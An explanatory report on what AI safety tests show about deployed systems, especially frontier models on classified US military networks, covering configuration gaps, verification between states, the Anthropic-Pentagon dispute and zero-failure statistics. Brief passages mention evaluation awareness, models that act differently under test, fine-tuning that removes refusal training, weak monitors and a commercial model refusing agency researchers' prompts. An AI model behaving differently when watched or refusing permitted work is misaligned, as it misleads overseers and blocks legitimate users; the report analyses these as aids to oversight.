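# Safety Tests of AI Models and Their Limits for Classified Military and Agentic Deployment

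## What does a safety test of an AI model examine?

In a safety test of an AI model, testers give the model chosen inputs under chosen conditions, record its output, and judge it against a standard of acceptable behaviour. The inputs might be questions about nerve agents, requests for malicious code, or an office task that gives the model a chance to cheat. AI companies test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also do some testing. O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds that such tests inform.

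The results of a safety test describe the model under the conditions of the test. An army or an intelligence service can run the same model on a secret network, for hours at a stretch, with tools and data that the testers never saw. A rival state that wants to know whether this arrangement is safe has to work out what, if anything, it can infer from the test results. That depends on exactly what the testers examined, which the name of the model alone does not specify.

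### A model and the system around it

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. They contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. During training, developers show the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts these numbers whenever the output misses the target. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model on their own computers, or train it further on new material. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change the model's behaviour on purpose or by accident.

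A model's weights do nothing without software to run them. To make a chatbot, a developer adds software that passes the user's message to the model and returns the reply. The developer usually also puts a block of standing instructions, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. A system prompt might tell the model to act as a bank's assistant and decline medical questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Here, a deployed system means the weights together with everything around them in use, including the people who operate it.

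An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. A tool is any function that software can run at the model's request, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. Software called a scaffold, or harness, connects the model to its tools. It sends the model a goal and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and the input for it, such as a search for a ship's name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches the step limit. Because the model only produces text and the scaffold carries out the actions, whoever writes the scaffold decides which actions are possible.

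Safeguards are measures that limit what a system does. Some are part of the model's weights, and others operate outside them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights. Classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden content, check inputs before they reach the model and outputs before they reach the user. Staff or software monitor for misuse. Permission limits block some tools or make the scaffold wait for a person's approval. Someone who copies the weights gets only the refusal training, and fine-tuning can remove that too.

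### What testers hold fixed

Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that testers judge the model or system by its outputs and actions without inspecting how it works inside. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so testers currently have little alternative. The 2025 paper *Safe for Whom?* divides tests into those that measure capabilities (what a model can do) and those that measure propensities (how it tends to behave). O'Brien's examples include RepliBench, a capability test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet without help, and SycEval, a propensity test of whether a model gives truthful answers when a false one would please the user more. Other tests measure how easily a user can get round a model's safeguards.

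In the simplest safety test, testers send the model hundreds or thousands of separate chat prompts, each in a fresh conversation, and a person or a grading program marks every reply. The testers fix the wording, the system prompt (or its absence), the lack of tools and the marking rule, so that only the reply can vary. The form of the answer is also a condition of the test, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends that evaluators pose safety questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and state which form each score comes from.

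In a scripted conversation, testers write the user's side in advance, often with a role and a story, and the model answers turn by turn, so each reply has to fit what came before. The testers choose the user's character, the order of events and the number of turns. A user whose lines are all written beforehand cannot react to what the model says, so some testers have a second model improvise the part. The model under test may say that it would delete a file or launch a missile, but the set-up gives it no way to do either.

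For an agent task, testers put the model in a scaffold with tools and a goal and let it work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. The sandbox might contain the mail server of a made-up company. Afterwards a grader checks which messages the agent opened and whether it forwarded one it should have kept private. The agent chooses its own steps, and two runs of the same task can go quite differently. But the testers still choose the scaffold, tools, messages and time limit, and no real person receives the mail.

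Red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, loosen these constraints by changing their approach as they go. Bengio and colleagues write that the results depend instead on the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. They warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

According to *Safe for Whom?*, most evaluations look at isolated prompts and replies and leave out the interface, the deployment context and the patterns of use that make up a real system. In all three settings, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

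### The parts of a deployment configuration

A deployment configuration is a full description of a deployed system's parts and settings at a given time. A hypothetical case shows what it includes. A company tests a new model as a general chat assistant, using several thousand prompts and a few scripted conversations, and the model does well. An intelligence service then obtains the weights and installs them on a secret network as an analysis agent. Every night, the agent reads the day's intercepted messages and satellite reports, picks out what deserves attention, and drafts an assessment by morning.

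| Part of the configuration | Chat test | Analyst agent | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | The company's release version | The same file, with no further training | No |
| Instructions | System prompt for a helpful assistant | Secret system prompt on priorities, sources and report format | Yes |
| Tools | None | Document search, database queries, code execution, internal mail | Yes |
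| Data sources | The testers' prompts | Intercepts, satellite reports, informants' accounts | Yes |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring by the company | Refusal training; the service has dropped the classifiers, which blocked talk of weapons, and the company cannot see the network | Yes |
| Permissions and length of autonomy | One reply at a time | Ten hours a night; may write to a shared database; needs approval to send mail | Yes |
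| Users | Testers in the role of the public | Analysts short of time, and officers who read only the summary | Yes |
| Surroundings | None to speak of | Other software that draws on the database, a crisis abroad, an opponent who plants false documents | Yes |

Seven of the eight parts have changed. When people call it the same model, they usually mean that the remaining part is unchanged.

The standard of good behaviour is also different. In the chat test, the safe reply to a request for a stranger's whereabouts was to refuse. Finding people is now part of the agent's job, and the service cares about other failures, such as stating a guess as fact, copying a secret into a report for people without clearance, or sending a message without approval. A model with a perfect score on the chat prompts could still fail in any of these ways, because none of the prompts tested for them.

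*Safety Under Scaffolding* notes that current interfaces to language models have a single slot for the system prompt, which has to hold both the safety instructions and the text that configures the scaffold. When the intelligence service writes its own instructions for the agent, it may therefore overwrite any safety instructions the company had put there. This is one reason to follow the paper's advice and evaluate the intended model, prompt and scaffold together.

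Engineers specify the roads, weather and traffic a self-driving car is designed for. A good record on dry suburban streets supports a claim about those streets, but engineers need evidence from snow to extend the claim to snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this principle to all deployed AI. It treats the users, environments and conditions of a measurement as part of the claim, so an evaluator must state them from the start.

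A safety test examines a configuration as it was on a particular date, and the service will later change its prompt, add a tool, or swap in a newer model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and its users change. It proposes that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when they no longer hold.

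### The testing gap and the declaration gap

Suppose the state that runs the analyst agent wants to reassure a rival. The state making a claim about its AI system is the declaring state, and the rival, which must decide how far to believe the claim, is the verifying state. There are then three configurations to distinguish: the one testers examined, the one the declaring state says it runs, and the one it actually runs.

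The testing gap is the difference between the configuration that was tested and the one that was declared. It would remain even if everyone were completely honest, because the problem is what can be inferred from the test results. The declaring state could hand over the entire "analyst agent" column of the table above, and the verifying state would still have only chat results for a system that works ten hours a night with access to a database. Drawing conclusions about the system from those results would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means treating a partial unit of analysis, such as one component in isolation, as enough to judge the whole.

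Bengio and colleagues find that this gap is wide in ordinary civilian use. They write that performance on pre-deployment tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", partly because some benchmarks do not measure the skill they claim to. For example, a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Testers also cannot foresee every use and every way to fail. Tests may still have some predictive value, and the review does not single out secret military networks. Applying its finding to them is a modest extrapolation, since secrecy leaves outside testers with less information. Statisticians treat the problem as distribution shift, a difference between the inputs and situations in testing and those in use, and can state the assumptions under which a test result still holds in use.

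The declaration gap is the difference between a system's declared configuration and its actual one. Suppose a state declares that a person approves each of the agent's messages and that nobody has retrained the model. In fact, an engineer switched off the approval step in March to clear a backlog, and in May the service fine-tuned the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. The missing approval step may be drift that the officials who signed the declaration didn't know about, while the retraining looks like concealment. The declaration would look the same to an outsider in either case.

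In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide a verifier's work into checking that declared uses are what the other party says they are and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They note that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should be tested. Testing the other party's public products helps little, because it misses non-public deployments, and a dishonest operator might recognise the tester by the prompts or network address and provide a tamer version.

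Copying makes a deployed model harder to monitor because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, the verifier needs to know of every running copy. A monitor who watched only the declared agent would miss a second one with the same weights and fewer restrictions. Baker and colleagues focus on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and say their methods do not necessarily cover small deployments. An agent that serves one team of analysts might need only a few machines. Remote attestation, a signed report from hardware about which software it has loaded, is one proposal for checking such machines, but the verifier must know they exist.

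A domestic regulator with real access is better placed. It can demand documents, log in to the system, question engineers and punish false statements. If it does all this well, the declared configuration will roughly match the actual one, and the regulator mainly has to judge whether the tests fit the use. Few overseers have that much access today. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can auditors rule out material deception by the company. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. O'Brien reports that outside evaluators, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lack the time and access for rigorous testing, and lists deployment configurations among the things developers might share with them.

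A rival state trying to verify a declaration has none of a regulator's powers, and the declaring state has good reason not to grant them, because a full configuration would reveal what its intelligence service can do. The declaring state also chooses what to declare. It can declare a configuration close to the tested one, with no code execution, a one-hour limit and approval for each message, so that the testing gap looks small and the published results look relevant. If the real agent has none of those limits, the difference falls in the declaration gap, between the declared and real configurations, where the verifying state is least likely to find it.

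## How are frontier models used on classified military networks?

The US military has run something close to the hypothetical analyst agent in the previous section. For more than two years, staff on classified American networks used Anthropic's model Claude to analyze intelligence and, according to press reports, to help find targets in a war. A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put much of this arrangement on the public record. Elsewhere, there is much less public evidence about classified uses of frontier models, the most capable ones available.

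### Impact Levels and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the information it may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not formally secret. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and people use Level 7 loosely for networks above that.

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI, is for unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that an OpenAI product joined the list of tools approved for such work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. Claude had received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. These approvals are mostly about whether a cloud service protects the data it holds, so an approved model could still present a guess as fact.

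In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to use their AI on Level 6 and 7 networks. Outsiders can learn from such agreements that the models may run there, but not what tools, data and permissions the models have, which is what would matter to a rival state. The best evidence on those details is about Claude.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic said in a statement on 27 February 2026 that in June 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks. The most detailed account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Many of its facts come from Anthropic's filings, but the government did not dispute them when it had the chance.

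Since March 2025 the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gave the models to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it had no role in the deployment and could not see the prompts, alter the models, or shut them down.

The safeguards also differed from those of the public product. Commercial Claude has software that looks for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. It could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The looser usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These two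 limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Anyone who used tests of commercial Claude to judge Claude Gov was therefore relying on tests of a different system. The difference also affected the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The commercial model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access that suited the agency's work.

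The Pentagon and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations before each new Claude model went into operational use. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised this work. These evaluations were probably closer to real use than anything Anthropic published, but a rival state has no access to the results. The evaluations also seem to have covered responses to prompts rather than long tasks with tools.

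The court also found that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. So the weights stay the same between replacements, but the department can change the instructions, data and connected software around them at any time.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-known of these environments is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, run by the data-analysis company Palantir. Steckler (2026) explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Maven has been in development since 2017 and relied mainly on computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Language models such as Claude are a recent addition.

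The BBC interviewed former US defence officials, contractors and others familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's report, analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential military targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for senior officers. Many of the sources spoke anonymously, so their account is weaker evidence than the court's findings. It is still the most specific public description of the workflow.

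The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Steckler writes that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. He also cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military. The official estimated that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

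The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from one official and counts targets processed, which is many times the number struck. It measures speed. Judging safety would require knowing how many of the 5,000 were mistakes and how many of those a person caught. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and maintains that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. But 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds. How carefully people could review targets at that pace depends on how many reviewers shared the work and how many of the targets reached them for a decision.

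Steckler mentions reports that Claude also had a role in the raid to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, though he notes that it is unclear what that role was.

### The dispute over usage limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

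Anthropic rested part of its case on testing, with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the Pentagon that Claude's training and testing did not make it safe for either use. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It feared that in surveillance Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and it argued that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose, so better test results might not have settled the matter.

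The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful tool. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to the limits. If that is accurate, his objection has some force, since a commander can hardly plan an operation that depends on getting a supplier's permission by phone. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during fighting. The court found no evidence that it could, and the government later retreated from the claim.

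On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal category Congress created to guard against sabotage. The Pentagon did so under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute does not require hostile intent,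 and that it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the model would refuse to cooperate during an operation.

The court based that fear partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model. If so, the judges drew a conclusion about a military system from the behaviour of a civilian one. Chat tests are a weak guide to classified use because they depend on the same kind of inference. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it.

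In October a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The deadline to stop had been the end of August. People who spoke to the BBC said the Pentagon was still using Claude a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, the BBC's report in Spanish, carried by Prensa Libre). Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove because it was so deeply integrated into Maven.

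The legal case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely based on the court's record in similar cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

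### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on 28 February 2026, the day after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms and quotes some of the contract. The company's three "red lines" prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

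Under the agreement, the models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on a drone. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls its safety stack, and can update the classifiers in it. It promises not to supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. An update of 2 March added that the Pentagon would not deliberately use the system to track or monitor Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

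On paper, this arrangement gives OpenAI far more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI's classifiers could catch a forbidden request from military staff, whereas Anthropic would never have known about it. But the public has only the company's description and a few quoted clauses, and those clauses permit more than the red lines do. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen it.

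OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only system cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device. This is plausible for a drone that has to choose its own target after losing its radio link. The argument has little relevance to a model in a data centre that compiles a list of targets for people to approve, which is roughly what the BBC's sources described Claude doing inside Maven.

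### The plan to train on classified data

In all the uses described so far, models read classified material but are not trained on it. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing having companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan.

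The training would take place in accredited data centres, where a copy of a model would learn from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The department first intended to measure how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

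Training a model on secret reports would change its weights, the one part of the configuration that stayed the same in the analyst example. It could weaken the model's refusal training, and the model might reveal some of what the reports contain to anyone able to query it. The government would then have good reason to treat the weights as secret, and outside testers could no longer examine the model in use.

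It is not publicly known whether the plan went ahead. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. This does not confirm that the plan went ahead, because a company could produce such a model with unclassified manuals.

### China and other states

Evidence about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is much poorer, with no known counterpart to the California court record or OpenAI's contract excerpts. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's openly available Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Their research paper shows interest in such a tool but doesn't prove that any unit uses it. Steckler cites reports that China trains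 soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. This training is more relevant to how China might attack an American system than to what it runs itself.

For most other states, the public evidence concerns smaller and more specialised AI. Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with software that helps them navigate or stay on a target the pilot has chosen. Some American allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven, according to TVN24, but it is unclear whether their data also went to Claude.

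An American official assessing a Chinese military agent would therefore have almost no information to start with, while a Chinese official would know considerably more about the American side, largely because Anthropic sued. The American record is still incomplete, and its most detailed part describes a system that the Pentagon has since switched off. The table uses the same parts as the analyst example, with safeguards split in two.

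| Part of the configuration | Claude on classified networks, until October 2026 | OpenAI's models under the February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and fine-tuning | Partly public: dedicated Claude Gov models; how their training differed is unclear | Partly public: safety-trained models; the published terms name no version |
| Instructions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tools | Partly public: integrated into Maven; no list of what Claude could search, run or change | Undisclosed |
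| Data sources | Partly public: satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence | Undisclosed |
| Safeguards: monitoring | Public: risk scores for prompts, no power to intervene, no access for Anthropic | Partly public: classifiers that OpenAI runs; what they block is unclear |
| Safeguards: usage limits | Public: bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Partly public: quoted clauses only |
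| Permissions and length of autonomy | Partly public: humans make the final decisions, according to the military; length of runs unknown | Partly public: cloud only, with a conditional limit on autonomous weapons; length of runs unknown |
| Users | Partly public: intelligence analysts and their superiors; numbers and training unknown | Partly public: no intelligence agencies without a new agreement; OpenAI staff involved |
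| Surroundings | Partly public: other language models in Maven, and the war with Iran | Undisclosed |

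## What does a clean test say about untested conditions?

Suppose a Chinese official obtained an honest report that one of these American systems had no failures in 10,000 test trials. The official would want to know how often the system fails in real use. Statisticians can answer that precisely if the real inputs resemble the test inputs. The answer gets weaker as the real inputs differ more from the test inputs, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate how much weaker.

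### The rule of three

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the test, meaning which kinds of input appear and how often, and let Q be the distribution in deployment. Assume for now that Q equals P, and let p be the unknown share of inputs from this distribution on which the system fails.

If a model fails each trial with probability p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, the chance of 10,000 clean trials would be about one in 22,000, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03% at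 95% confidence.

The rule of three gives a likely upper limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in a series of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can claim only that the complication rate is probably below 3%. The rule also applies to AI tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, so the true rate could be anything from zero to about 0.11%.

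Nuclear engineers use a stricter version, with 99% confidence and 4.6 in place of 3. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how engineers put the protection computer at the Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in at most one emergency in 1,000. The industrial standard IEC 61508 permits this calculation only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as real ones, the trials are independent, the testers can detect any failure, and no failures occur. A reactor's protection system comes close to meeting these conditions, because its software starts from the same state each time and the right response to an emergency is to shut the reactor down. An AI agent doing intelligence work on a secret network may meet none of them.

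### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Testers can relax the equal-distribution condition if they know how far Q departs from P. P(x) and Q(x) are how often input x comes up in testing and in deployment, and f(x) is the chance that the system fails on it. The failure rate in testing is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs, and the rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x) × f(x). If no input is more than B times as common in deployment as in testing, then Q(x) ≤ B × P(x) for every x. Each term in the second sum is then at most B times the matching term in the first, so the failure rate in deployment is at most B times the rate in testing. If B is 10, a 0.03% bound on the testing rate gives a 0.3% bound on the deployment rate.

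Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system that faces five kinds of emergency and has passed 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. Only six of the tests were of the rarest kind. If that kind made up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, it would be 51 times as common in use as in testing, so B would be 51. The simple formula then gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Six clean tests rule out very little, since a system that failed on a third of such cases would still pass all six about 9% of the time. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind lowers the bound to 0.22%.

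That remedy requires the testers to know that the rare kind of input exists. If P gives zero weight to an input that can occur in deployment, there is no B, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

Suppose 95% of deployment inputs follow P and the other 5% are of a kind never tested, such as intercepts in an untested language. The clean tests give no information about that 5%, so in the worst case the system fails on all of it. With a 0.03% bound on the failure rate for inputs from P, the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 5.03%. More testing on inputs from P hardly helps, because even a million clean trials would leave the bound just above 5%.

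The hypothetical analyst agent works with tools and secret data that its chat tests never included. Its untested share is therefore 100%, which makes the upper bound on its failure rate 100% too. The agent won't necessarily always fail, but its clean record alone puts no limit on its failure rate. Anyone who quotes a lower figure is relying on a belief about how the model's behavior carries over from one setting to another.

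### Tasks with many steps

So far, a trial has been a single reply. An agent may take 1,000 steps in a night. If each step fails with probability 0.03%, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 26%, or roughly one night in four. Like the 0.03%, the 26% is an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower. It carries the same 95% confidence because the calculation contains only one unknown rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up separate bounds for several components, by contrast, makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

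The 26% figure also depends on steps being independent, which they aren't. As *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, each step of an agent depends on context from earlier steps. If the agent misreads a document early on, the next twenty steps may all go wrong. When failures cluster this way at the same average rate, more nights have no failures, but the nights with failures have more of them. In the extreme case, where every step fails or none does, the chance of any failure is only 0.03%. However the steps depend on each other, the chance of any failure cannot exceed 30%, the sum of the individual probabilities.

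But the average rate may not stay at 0.03%. By step 800, the agent is reading its own earlier text, including any mistakes, and a test of single replies doesn't cover that condition. If this raised the rate to 0.3% per step, a 1,000-step task would include at least one failure about 95% of the time.

Safeguards are also weaker when their errors are correlated. Suppose an agent and its checker each miss 1% of forged documents. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same forgery once in 10,000 forgeries. If the checker is a second copy of the same model with the same blind spot, this could happen once in 100.

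A failed step does not always ruin the task. The agent can recover if someone or something notices the failure before it has outside effects and the earlier state can be restored. If a search for a misspelled ship's name returns nothing, the agent can try again. A false entry in a shared database is harmless until an officer acts on it, but nobody can take back a secret report once an outsider has read it. If checks caught 90% of failed steps in time, the chance of an uncorrected failure would drop from 26% to about 3%. Limiting the agent's permissions also helps. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps could do lasting damage, the chance that at least one of them fails would be about 0.3%.

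### Failures too rare to appear in testing

If a failure happens on average once in 10 million trials, a test of one million trials has about a 90.5% chance of missing it, since (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.905. At the same rate, a system that handles 100 million requests would produce about ten such failures. The single analyst agent, running 1,000 steps a night, has less than a 4% chance of one in a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected incidents.

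Finding rare failures by direct testing takes many trials, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, rather than recording one pass or failure. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as the number of prompts increased, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to forecast the risk at larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

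Reichherzer and colleagues use two versions of a model, from before and after safety fine-tuning. They shift the model's word probabilities in the direction opposite to the safety training until a given failure becomes common, measure how often it happens, and extrapolate back to estimate its rate in the unshifted model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded outputs, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. The method needs both versions of the model and their full word probabilities, which a rival state would not have for a classified system. It also measures only failures that somebody has already thought of.

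*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures nobody has thought of by putting an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The method suits developers who fix problems as they find them and so never have a clean record. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every trial and stops testing when it is low enough. The basic version requires inputs drawn from the deployment distribution, but an extension allows a different test distribution if the testers know how to correct for the difference.

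### Changes in inputs, right answers and actions

The bound with B deals with changes in how often each input comes up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The right answer for each image stays the same, since a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark. The bound relies on this because it uses the same f(x) for testing and deployment.

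The right answer can change even when the inputs don't, as when someone asks the analyst agent to find a stranger. In that case, the 0.03% figure would be wrong even if Q equaled P exactly and B were 1.

It can be hard to tell from the data which kind of change has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one experiment, customers became less active. In another, a simulated database fault replaced half the activity records with zeros, which made customers look less active but had no effect on who would cancel. The researchers estimated the model's accuracy by reweighting old examples to match the new data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the database was faulty. In the faulty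 case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

A clean chat test also doesn't cover the actions a model can take when a scaffold runs its commands. A grader might well pass a chat reply that contains a command to delete a folder, but with a scaffold, the same reply to the same prompt results in the folder being deleted.

### What would justify extending the result

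To apply the 0.03% to Q, the official would first have to assume that the tests covered every kind of deployment input and that B is small. The operator could support these assumptions by sorting logged inputs into categories, comparing their frequencies with the test mix, and adding tests where a category is thin. Hodge and colleagues also recommend monitoring for inputs outside the conditions a system is meant for. But in the experiments in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), detectors that relied on a language model's confidence or on features of its inputs missed a change in how often each answer was the correct one. A simple statistical test on the model's decisions caught 95–99% of the affected data streams. For a classified system, only the declaring state would have the logs, so the verifying state would have to trust its claim about B.

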